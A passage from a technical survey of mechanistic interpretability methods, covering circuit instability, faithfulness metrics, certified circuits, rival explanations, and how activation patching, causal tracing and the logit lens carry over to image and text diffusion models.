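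They take this to mean that a component's effect isn't a fixed property of the component. But the average effect can be estimated precisely even if the effect varies between prompts. If the effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, a sample of 400 prompts gives the average a standard error of 0.05. It is more worrying if the network handles some prompts differently from others, as Rai and colleagues found for several tasks. The average may then describe neither group, and using more prompts won't help, though plotting the effect for each prompt might.

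Selecting a circuit from the scores adds more instability. If the cut-off falls between connections that score 0.101 and 0.099, a tiny change in the prompts can change which one is selected. This is a reason to report how often each connection appears across the resamples, as well as which connections were selected.

### Varying the ablation and the metric

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into testing a circuit:

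- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to patch components, connections or whole paths;
- what to replace the activations with;
- which token positions to patch;
- whether to run the original prompt or the contrast prompt;
- whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it.

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same combination of choices. Varying these choices on published circuits often changed the faithfulness scores significantly.

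Some of this is expected, because different ablations test different abilities. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences tests only whether the circuit selects the right name, while replacing them with zeros also tests whether it can determine that a name comes next. A circuit can score high on the first test and low on the second without contradiction. Miller and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state precisely what they are claiming, and don't prescribe one correct ablation.

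*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) examines whether circuits are reliable enough to use in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. The study varied seven choices at once: the search objective, ablation, prompt corruption, metric, size threshold, prompt wording and prompt sample. It ran 15,840 analyses of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The table shows how often two analyses produced different statements.

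| Pairs of analyses compared | Different statements |
|---|---|
| Any two | 73.2% |
| Same sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same ablation | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Random circuits, same size | 42.3% |

The most common statement was "early layers, distributed" (41% of analyses), and the next most common was "late layers, sparse" (28%). So two competent analysts could easily reach opposite conclusions about where GPT-2 small does this task.

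Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Size also affects the finding that the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its connections. If a 10-connection circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection one, their Jaccard index is 0.1%, although they don't conflict. The 27.5% is therefore a fairer figure, but it may understate the disagreement, because every circuit with 5,000 connections or more produced the same statement, as did random circuits of that size. Among smaller circuits, 34% to 58% of same-size pairs disagreed, depending on the size.

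Circuits that look different might still do the same job. Mahale's evidence against this is weaker than it seems. The circuits succeeded on the same prompts no more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the least accurate circuits were right only about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing between two names, so their successes had little reason to coincide. The most accurate were right 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, so they differed only in their occasional mistakes.

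The study covers one model and one task, but it's still good evidence that a circuit from a single analysis needs checking. Even a small version of this test would help. Two ablations, two metrics and three circuit sizes require only twelve analyses, and the researcher can report which components appear in all of them.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses resampling to provide a mathematical guarantee. The method runs a circuit-finding algorithm on 1,000 random subsets of the examples, dropping each example with probability p. A component is included in the circuit if the algorithm selects it in more than a share τ of the subsets, and excluded if the algorithm rejects it in more than a share τ. The remaining components are undecided, and the final circuit also leaves them out.

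The guarantee, at 99.9% confidence, is that the decisions don't change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

If a subset drops all r edited examples, the edits don't affect it. This happens with probability pʳ, so the edits can lower a component's selection rate by at most 1 − pʳ. The formula therefore gives the largest r for which the rate stays above one half.

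For images, the default settings are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which give r = 1. One edit could lower a selection rate from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority but no longer meets the 95% rule. A rerun on the edited examples could therefore leave the component undecided. The guarantee seems to be that a component won't switch from "in" to "out", which is slightly weaker than the paper's wording. With larger sets of examples, Anani and colleagues reached r = 59.

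On identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits kept 100% accuracy with 58% fewer connections than those from EAP-IG. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, compared with 7% for the full network. The image results are harder to interpret because each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100%.

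The guarantee also covers only changes to the examples. A different ablation or metric could still give a different circuit, and if the underlying algorithm consistently picks the wrong component, the procedure will certify that component.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a stable result may be one of many that fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)".

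They first tried every circuit in the network and found 85 that reproduced its output perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates that matched their activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent labellings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They tested each candidate by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. 159 candidates passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

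There are so many labellings partly because a neuron's activations can often be divided in more than one way. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any output above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we set the cut-off at 1.5. These labels count as rivals in the total of 45,543, but describing the neuron as adding up its inputs would cover both. There are therefore probably fewer deep disagreements than the total.

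In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn many more tasks, so it's hard to say which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

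### Does an explanation have to be unique?

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value. Méloux and colleagues argue that mechanistic explanations aren't identifiable under the field's current tests, because incompatible explanations can all get perfect scores. If so, a perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is the right one.

A further experiment can sometimes decide between rival explanations. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two components, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. They are the same size, so preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help. But if an experimenter sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead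 rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the circuit with both. Interventions don't always narrow the choice to one, though, since the 159 placements for XOR had already passed tests of this kind.

A common reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it lets people predict and control the model well enough for some purpose. If two accounts of the red door lead to the same edit, and the edit works, a designer has no reason to choose between them. This position came up in a dispute over patching directions in activation space. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such patches can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found with distributed alignment search still allow people to predict and manipulate the model. Both groups can be right, because an explanation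 can misrepresent how the model normally works and still be useful for predicting and manipulating it.

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also pass the test but fail later. For example, pruning seemed to stop Stable Diffusion from reproducing memorised images until adjusted prompt embeddings brought them back.

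The pragmatic reply therefore seems right for many uses, provided that the tests cover the conditions in which people will rely on the explanation. It is less useful for claiming that a model *can't* do something, because that requires ruling out every other route to the behaviour, which is close to what the pragmatist hoped to avoid. When several explanations remain, it is more honest to report all of them, as *The Dead Salmons* recommends.

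### Predicting a new experiment

An explanation written after seeing the results can usually be made to fit them, so predicting the effect of a new intervention on new prompts is a harder test. *The Dead Salmons* treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network and scores it by its average error over a chosen set of experiments, which lets people compare very different kinds of explanation.

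The most useful experiments are those for which rival explanations predict different results. The table compares four explanations of how heads A and B produce "Mary". It gives the answer each one predicts after patching from the sentence in which Mary gives the apple.

| Explanation | Patch A | Patch B | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | John | Mary | John |
| Only B matters | Mary | John | John |
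| Either is enough | Mary | Mary | John |
| Both are needed | John | John | John |

Patching both heads doesn't distinguish between any of these. Patching each head separately distinguishes all four.

A prediction should also be specific enough to fail. "Patching this head will lower the logit difference" might be true of half of all heads. A better prediction is that patching the head will switch the model's answer to "John" on at least 80% of new sentences, and that patching another named head in the same layer will change the answer on fewer than 10%. The new sentences should vary in ways that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, such as using different names or adding a clause at the start.

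Likewise, to test the claim that the text encoder's vector at "door" already carries the colour red, the researcher should swap that vector using objects, colours and starting noises that weren't used to form the claim.

Writing predictions down in advance prevents people from adjusting them later. Mahale published the analysis plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. None of this is necessary for exploratory work, which is meant to produce ideas rather than test them.

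### What a report of a mechanism should contain

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that fields such as medical AI make little use of interpretability findings because nobody can certify them. They propose a platform where researchers continually review one another's work and post replications and negative results, and from which experts could develop shared guidelines. In the meantime, a report that claims to have found a mechanism should include:

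- the claim in one sentence, and whether the evidence for it is observational or comes from interventions;
- the component, contrast input, intervention, outcome measure and range of prompts;
- the number of components and settings the researcher tried, and the correction for that number;
- the score of a suitable control, such as an untrained network or random circuits of the same size;
- the size of the effect with its margin of error, and how often each component reappears when the prompts are resampled or reworded;
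- results with at least one other ablation and one other metric, even if they disagree;
- the rival explanations that still fit, and an experiment that could separate them;
- the predictions made in advance, including the ones that failed;
- the code and prompts, so that someone else can repeat the analysis.

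## What carries over between language and diffusion models

Researchers developed most of these methods and checks on language models. To say that one of them "transfers" to diffusion models can mean three things:

- The procedure runs. An experimenter can store and overwrite activations in any network, so activation patching runs on Stable Diffusion.
- Its assumptions hold. In GPT-2 small, a patch to a head carries only what differs between the two prompts. In an image model, a patch after the first step also carries part of the other picture.
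- The findings match. Causal tracing pointed to MLPs in language models, but to a self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

Being able to run a causal method on a diffusion model doesn't establish what the method measures there. For example, *DreamReader* (2026) is an open-source toolkit for patching, ablating and steering text-to-image models at chosen modules and denoising steps. It shows that these procedures run, but a user still has to work out what a patch at step 20 measures.

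### What is different about an image model

An image diffusion model applies the same weights at every denoising step, just as a language model applies the same weights for each token it writes. Most patching studies of language models avoid this repetition by measuring only the next token. Studies of image models can't do the same, because one pass doesn't produce a finished picture. An experimenter can patch a layer at a single step, but editing the layer's weights affects every step.

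A diffusion model's output is also continuous, so there is no correct token to score and a judge has to evaluate the output instead. It also means there is no unembedding matrix for reading intermediate activations as words. As a partial substitute, Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about an unfinished picture. They adapted this from LatentQA, the task of answering questions about a language model's activations.

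Guidance uses two passes and has no counterpart in ordinary text generation, so patching methods for language models don't specify which pass to patch. The separate text encoder is easier to study because it is a transformer that reads text.

Random seeds add a second source of variation. With n prompts and m starting noises for each, the variance of an average effect is

σ²(prompts)/n + σ²(noise)/(nm)

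Using more noises per prompt reduces only the second term. If the standard deviation is 0.2 between prompts and 0.4 between noises, 50 prompts with 20 noises each give a standard error of 0.031. Treating the 1,000 pictures as independent would give 0.014, less than half the correct value.

Two pictures also don't line up position by position the way two matched sentences do. *ActErase* (2026), which erases concepts by replacing activations, warns that patching a whole feature map often damages unrelated parts of the image, so it uses a mask to patch only the activations linked to the concept. The mask makes the edits cleaner, but it also makes the experiment depend on a guess about where the concept is.

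The table applies the three questions to image diffusion models.

| Family | Does the procedure run? | Do its assumptions hold? | Do the findings match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Yes, with a copy of the activations for every step | Partly, because a patch can carry the other picture as well as the changed word | Partly: small sets of components can control an attribute, but the sites differ between models |
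| Attention weights and probes | Yes, because both need only recorded values | Partly: weights still leave out the value vectors, and a probe's accuracy applies to the steps tested | Mostly, on their limits: a map can mislead, and a decodable property may resist control |
| Shapley values | Yes, but every coalition needs a new picture | The axioms hold, but the value function also depends on the noise, the judge and the steps altered | Unknown, because the component scores computed so far are gradient estimates |
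| Causal discovery | Yes, on features recorded at several steps | Partly: fresh noise gives features their own variation, but much of the picture goes unrecorded | Unknown, because nobody has compared tested arrows on a common task |

### Diffusion models that write text

GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion differ in their data, architecture, output and generation process, so a difference in findings is hard to attribute to any one of these. Diffusion language models are a closer comparison to GPT-2 because they also produce text and largely keep the transformer architecture, but they generate the text differently.

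These models also differ from one another. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, while Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model. Both fill in masked positions. According to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma has no mask token. It starts with up to 256 random tokens, keeps those it predicts with high confidence at each step, and replaces the rest with new random ones. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports that LLaDA in practice generates text almost from left to right, while Dream's order is more flexible.

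In all three, positions in the text being generated can attend to later ones, which changes what a patch tests. In GPT-2 small, patching the first "Mary" in the apple sentence has no effect, because the contrast sentence is the same up to that point. In LLaDA, the same patch can have an effect, because that position can attend to the later name.

Masking could help when computing Shapley values. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that masked training gives a model a learned representation of "no information at this position". If the players are words, an experimenter can mask the missing ones and stay close to inputs the model saw in training. This doesn't help when the players are attention heads, which are never removed during training, and masking isn't available in DiffusionGemma.

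Methods don't transfer automatically from image diffusion to text either. *Diffusion-CAM* (2026) argues that DAAM, which maps words onto generated images, can't be applied directly to diffusion models that answer questions about images.

### Where LLaDA and Dream recall facts

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated causal tracing on LLaDA and Dream. They compared each with an ordinary model of the same size and depth, LLaMA-3-8B for LLaDA and Qwen2.5-7B for Dream. Starting from 1,209 facts, they kept those that each model already answered correctly. After noising the subject, they scored each restored activation by the percentage of the lost probability that it brought back:

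100 × (P(restored) − P(noised)) / (P(clean) − P(noised))

For the diffusion models, eight masks were added after the prompt, and the answer was read at the first one. Each measurement used only one run of the network, because repeated denoising would mix the contributions of different steps.

In all four models, the MLPs with the largest effect were in the early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. But the effect was weaker in the diffusion models. Among facts that both models in a pair answered with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak effect was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's.

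Park and Jo conclude that the diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. Their result could also arise because the noise spreads further. Attention runs in both directions, so a noised subject also corrupts the positions before it, and restoring one position leaves more corruption in place.

They then checked the location in two other ways, by multiplying each MLP's output by its gradient and by setting the MLPs in a ten-layer window to zero. They also edited facts in every four-layer window to see where edits worked best. The table gives the rank correlation across layers between each result and causal tracing.

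| Compared with causal tracing | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Setting MLPs to zero | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success of edits | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Removal and restoration often disagree, so their agreement in the first two rows is good evidence for the location. The exact values are weaker evidence because neighbouring windows share most of their layers, leaving few independent points.

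In Dream, edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had fallen. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. LLaDA's correlation of 0.98 doesn't contradict this finding, because Hase and colleagues compared facts within a layer, whereas Park and Jo averaged over facts and compared layers. A high correlation between averages doesn't show that tracing one fact reveals the best layer for editing it.

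We also can't tell whether diffusion training caused Dream's low figure, because Park and Jo report these correlations only for the diffusion models. The pattern may have come from Qwen.

### Edits that fail halfway through an answer

Park and Jo made their edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes several MLP layers. It worked well in all four models when the new answer was a single token. They then tested longer answers, with 200 facts for each length. The table gives the percentage of edits that made the model produce the new answer.

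| Tokens in the answer | LLaMA | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

The problem was that the edit to change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami" was optimised only with both words masked. During generation, the model fills in one word and then predicts the other with the first visible, a condition the optimisation never included.

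One test of this explanation used edits after which LLaDA predicted every token correctly from a fully masked answer. Revealing the first correct token then made at least one of the remaining predictions wrong in 33% to 53% of cases. The correction also fits the edit to partly filled answers, with the revealed tokens chosen at random.

The correction used four times as many optimisation steps in LLaDA, which accounts for some of the improvement. With the extra steps but only fully masked answers, LLaDA reached 39% on four-token answers, compared with 27% before and 73% with the correction. Most of the gain therefore came from the partly filled answers.

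Three more pairs of models showed the same decline with length and a recovery after the correction. In one of the diffusion models, DiffuGPT-m, tracing peaked at the subject's first token, but edits worked best at its last token (91% against 62%).

Findings about where language models recall information carried over to diffusion models, but the assumption that a model produces its whole answer from one known state does not hold for them. Diffusion models also pass through many intermediate states, so an intervention that works at one denoising step needs to be tested at the others.

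### Circuits before and after conversion

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared circuits in two models before and after their conversion to diffusion. Qwen2.5-7B became Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B became DiffuLLaMA. There were four tasks:

- indirect objects, as in the apple sentence;
- "greater than", in which the model must name a year later than one in the prompt;
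- Countdown, in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target;
- infilling, in which it must supply a missing phrase between two passages.

For each task and pair of models, the comparison used 500 examples that both models got right. Connections were scored with EAP-IG, and the top 1,000 in each model were kept. The clean and contrast inputs had the same masks and denoising schedule and differed only in the visible text, because different masks would themselves have changed the activations.

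The reported overlap is a Jaccard index, J. Two sets of 1,000 connections with index J share 2,000J/(1 + J) of them, which gives the approximate counts below. The last two columns show the average layer, weighted by attribution score.

| Task | Pair | Shared connections | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Qwen, Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect objects | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
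| Greater than | Qwen, Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater than | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen, Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong, Lee and Jo conclude that conversion largely preserves the old mechanism when the preceding text is enough to find the answer, and reorganises it when the answer depends on the whole sequence. The important connections in Countdown and infilling moved about ten layers earlier, which supports this conclusion. They still found this shift when they resampled the prompts or kept fewer connections.

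The overlap in connections supports this claim less well. Qwen and Dream share more connections on infilling than on the indirect-object task, even though infilling is supposed to be one of the reorganised tasks.

Removing the shared connections cut accuracy on indirect objects to 28.1%, while removing equally many unshared ones left it at 92.4%. The shared connections may have higher attribution scores, which could explain the difference, so a better control would remove the same number of unshared connections with similar scores. In Countdown, removing the early-layer structures did more damage than removing random or late ones.

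Two baselines would make the overlap easier to interpret. The first is how many connections two analyses of Qwen alone would share, since small changes to the prompts can substantially alter an EAP-IG circuit. The second is the overlap between Qwen and a copy trained further on ordinary next-word prediction. Without it, we can't separate the effect of diffusion from that of extra training. Kong, Lee and Jo acknowledge that the training objective, data and generation method changed together, and they don't claim that the top 1,000 connections form a complete circuit.

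### The logit lens in diffusion language models

Kong, Lee and Jo also used the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token. Components in the ordinary models tended to favour a few relevant tokens strongly, while those in the diffusion models had weaker preferences. On the "greater than" task, one measure of this preference was 3.107 in Qwen and 0.085 in Dream.

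They suggest that diffusion models spread the work over more components. But the lens might also fit the converted model's activations less well, which would make the same components look less specialised than they are. For a similar reason, they treat the lens only as a diagnostic.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applied the lens at every layer and denoising step in four diffusion language models. The predictions came to match the final text gradually in the two small models, but abruptly at certain layers in Dream and LLaDA. The abrupt change could again mean either that the model settles on a token at that layer or that the unembedding matrix can't decode its activations before then.

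### What the DiffusionGemma study tried

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report that they "struggled to get the logit lens working well on intermediate layers" and list the reason as an open question. One suggestion is to try a tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer.

The lens was more useful between denoising steps. DiffusionGemma passes two things to the next step: the current tokens and a vector for each position,

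s = Σ p(token) · embedding(token)

where p is the probability the model gives to each possible token. This vector is a weighted average of token embeddings, so it should be easier to interpret than an arbitrary activation.

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the vector the model needs by keeping the probabilities above 3% and making the rest equal. Scores on coding, maths and science benchmarks stayed at their usual level. They also stayed there when only the eight most likely tokens were kept.

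Whether the vectors are interpretable affects estimates of opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a state people can interpret. The estimated upper bound for DiffusionGemma is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the corresponding ordinary model, if the vectors are uninterpretable, and 1.1 times if they are interpretable. The larger figure assumes 48 denoising steps, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16.

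To test whether the vectors are interpretable, they looked at the tokens above the 3% cut-off on 800 user prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% matched or resembled a token in the final output within ten positions. This criterion is loose, because "resembled" means being among the 50 nearest neighbours of a final token, and with 21 positions, about 1,000 different tokens could qualify. Comparing the tokens with an unrelated response would show how many match by chance.

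Engels and colleagues also watched the model's predictions change from step to step. In one case, they asked it to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, worked out the later numbers, and then replaced the 3 with "Gold". They call the 3 causally necessary but didn't alter it. Changing it to another digit partway through and checking whether the later numbers change would test the claim.

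The study therefore shows that little information needs to pass between denoising steps, but not how the layers use it. Engels and colleagues list circuit analysis and activation patching across steps as future work. Sparse autoencoders may help. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that they find interpretable features in other diffusion language models, and that steering with these features often works better than it does in ordinary language models.

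### A fair test of transfer

A convincing test would change only how the model generates. It would involve several steps:

1. Take one trained language model, convert a copy to masked diffusion, and train a second copy on the same text from left to right for equally long.
2. Choose prompts that both copies answer correctly, and use the same contrast inputs and outcome measure.
3. Repeat the analysis on each copy to find out how much the results vary within one model.
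4. If the method needs adapting for diffusion, first check the adapted version on a small diffusion model with a known circuit.
5. Decide in advance what would count as the same finding, then test it at several denoising steps.

The studies by Park and Jo and by Kong, Lee and Jo come closest to this, but neither includes the second copy. A researcher could extend the test to images by comparing a diffusion language model with an image diffusion transformer. Both generate by repeated denoising, so the main remaining differences would be the medium and the text encoder.

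In early 2025, Lin, Basu and colleagues described extracting task-specific circuits from multimodal models as an open problem. *DifFRACT* has since traced pathways through an image diffusion transformer, but several combinations of method and model still seem untried. None of the studies discussed here has searched for backup components in a diffusion model by removing the primary ones first, or applied a method like CircuitLasso to a diffusion language model, although the fresh random tokens in DiffusionGemma would give later activations some variation of their own.

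None of them has estimated Shapley values for attention heads by running coalitions in a diffusion model. LLaDA would be a practical place to start. For a one-token answer, each coalition takes a single forward pass, so running every coalition that can be formed from ten heads would take 1,024 passes per prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, with 28 steps and two guidance passes per step, the same experiment would take 57,344 passes for each combination of prompt and starting noise.

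## Choosing and combining methods for a given question

A researcher choosing a method should write down the claim they want to make before considering the limits set by the model, the prompts and the budget. More computation doesn't change the kind of claim a method can support. For example, a probe trained on a million prompts still shows only that information is present.

### From the claim to a method

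The table lists the least validation each claim needs and the strongest wording its result permits. The numbers in the last column are invented.

| Claim wanted | Method | Least validation | Wording permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information is present | Probe | New prompts, a control task, a baseline trained on the input | "A linear probe can read the door's colour from this layer at step 5" |
| A head draws on a word | Attention weights scaled by value vectors | Patch the attention weights alone | "At 'to', this head draws mostly on the position of 'Mary'" |
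| A component matters | Activation patching in both directions | Random components for comparison, a second metric, new prompts | "Giving this head its contrast value lowers the logit difference by 0.3 on these prompts" |
| Components share credit | Shapley values from real coalitions | Standard errors, a second replacement value, removal effects alongside | "This head adds 0.3 on average over coalitions of these ten heads" |
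| A pathway exists | Patching of single connections | Random connections for comparison, new prompts | "Part of head A's effect passes through head B's queries" |
| Two features are linked | Regression on recorded activations | New prompts; to claim influence, change one feature and measure the other | "Feature A helps to predict feature B" |
| A behaviour can be removed | Edit or ablation | Attempts to bring the behaviour back, tests of unrelated behaviour | "The edit stops the behaviour under these attacks" |

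The first row lists many controls because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, early probing studies lacked consistent baselines and often didn't check their claims causally.

Limited access to the model may rule out some of these methods. If a company offers only a text interface, a researcher can delete words from the prompt and see how the answer changes, but can't test any component inside the model. Recorded activations are enough for probes, attention maps and regression. Exact patching and Shapley values require running the network and overwriting values inside it, and attribution patching also requires gradients.

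The next step is to check whether a good contrast input exists. If the prompts can't be matched token by token, an average over similar prompts is a reasonable substitute, as long as it removes only the information under study. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) averaged each head's output over sentences with three unrelated names, computing a separate average for each sentence template so that the grammar stayed the same. They found that setting outputs to zero instead gave noisy results.

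Redundancy is harder to judge in advance, but patching the five strongest components together is a quick test. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the five separate effects, the components probably compensate for one another, and single patches will understate their effects. The researcher should then patch groups of components, or every subset if there are only about ten components.

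The choice of method also depends on the number of components to test. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) recommend gradient estimates for heads and neurons, which are numerous and tend to have fairly linear effects. For whole layers or windows of layers, they suggest ordinary patching if there is enough compute. The 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, too many to patch one at a time.

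### What each method costs

The table shows how many passes through GPT-2 small each method needs to score the model's 144 heads. Exact patching needs one run on each prompt and one more for each head. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses the same three passes to score every connection as well. Estimating Shapley values from L random orders of N components takes L(N + 1) runs, a count also given in *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of robot control.

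| Method | One prompt pair | 200 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 146 forward | 29,200 forward |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 400 forward, 200 backward |
| Shapley values, 1,000 orders | 145,000 forward | 145,000 forward if the pairs share the orders |
| Regression on cached activations | 2 forward, but no usable result | 400 forward, plus the fit |

Shapley values therefore take about 1,000 times as many runs as exact patching on one pair. With 200 pairs, five orders per pair still give an unbiased estimate of the average Shapley value, because the values for separate prompts can be averaged. Drawing 1,000 orders for each pair would take 29 million runs and isn't needed to estimate this average.

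Regression takes little extra work only if the researcher already has many prompts. One pair of prompts gives two observations, and a straight line fits any two points, so every head whose output changed would predict every later head perfectly. Even 200 pairs are few for a late head, which has up to 132 earlier heads as possible predictors.

Regression is most attractive when there are thousands of SAE features. Yin and colleagues used it to choose features for a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. The training data linked profession with gender, so they removed the gender-related features by hand. On Gemma-2-9B, regression took 107 seconds and the intervention-based SHIFT took 908, excluding manual work. After retraining, the classifiers scored 96.9% and 96.0%, respectively, on balanced data. The regression doesn't show how Gemma represents gender, but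 that isn't necessary here because the balanced test measures the outcome directly.

Image models multiply these costs. Suppose an experimenter patches 100 components one at a time, with 50 denoising steps, two guidance passes per step and ten starting noises:

100 × 50 × 2 × 10 = 100,000 passes

This count is for one prompt pair. The unpatched runs add another 2,000 passes, and 20 pairs would take about 2 million in total. Testing every component separately at every step would take 2.55 million passes for a single pair, even if each run started from a stored, partly denoised image instead of from noise.

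Screening makes this more manageable. Testing all 100 components with two noises takes 20,000 passes, and retesting the best ten with ten new noises takes another 10,000. The new noises matter because some of the ten will have done well in the first round by luck.

### Which estimates to check exactly

In a small model with 144 heads, the simplest plan is to patch every head exactly. In a larger model, attribution patching can screen the components first. Exact patches of the top-ranked components then remove false positives, but they can't recover an important component that the screen ranked low. Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching recovered 95% of the top 20 heads on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, missing about one.

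Kramár and colleagues identify two common reasons for such misses, one of which is saturation. Suppose a head's attention weight on "Mary" is 0.99 and a patch lowers the pre-softmax score by 6. The weight falls to about 0.20, but the softmax is nearly flat at 0.99, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.06. To fix this, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the later steps. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

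The other reason is cancellation. If a head raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later heads, its total effect is 0.2. If the indirect effect is overestimated by a quarter, the estimated total is zero. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer, or 12 for GPT-2 small.

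Some of the budget is also worth spending on components with low estimates. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of them to put a statistical limit on how large any missed effect could be. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* instead adds the median error of such a sample to every unchecked estimate. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than spending the same time checking the largest estimates.

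Exact patching is sometimes better than using corrections learned on earlier prompts. For subject–verb agreement, 32 exact patches per layer were enough to reduce the error to 1%, whereas indirect objects required 2,416. Learned corrections save more work than they take to learn only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts, and in one model they raised the error on indirect objects by 52%. Exact patches are therefore the better choice for someone with 200 prompts.

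### Case 1: the heads that produce "Mary"

To show that certain heads make GPT-2 small answer "Mary" rather than "John", and that information passes between them in a certain order, researchers need to patch components and then the connections between them. Wang and colleagues' study is an example of this approach.

The first step was to check that the model could do the task. Over 100,000 sentences, it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. If it had often been wrong, there would have been little behaviour to explain, and the next step would have been to find easier sentences or another model.

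The contrast prompt replaces the names with three unrelated ones, which also removes the repetition. A researcher studying only the last step, copying the name, could swap the two names instead.

A sensible first experiment is to patch each of the 144 heads in both directions, which takes 58,000 runs for 200 pairs, including the unpatched runs. If some heads have large restoration effects but small removal effects, the next step should be to patch groups of heads.

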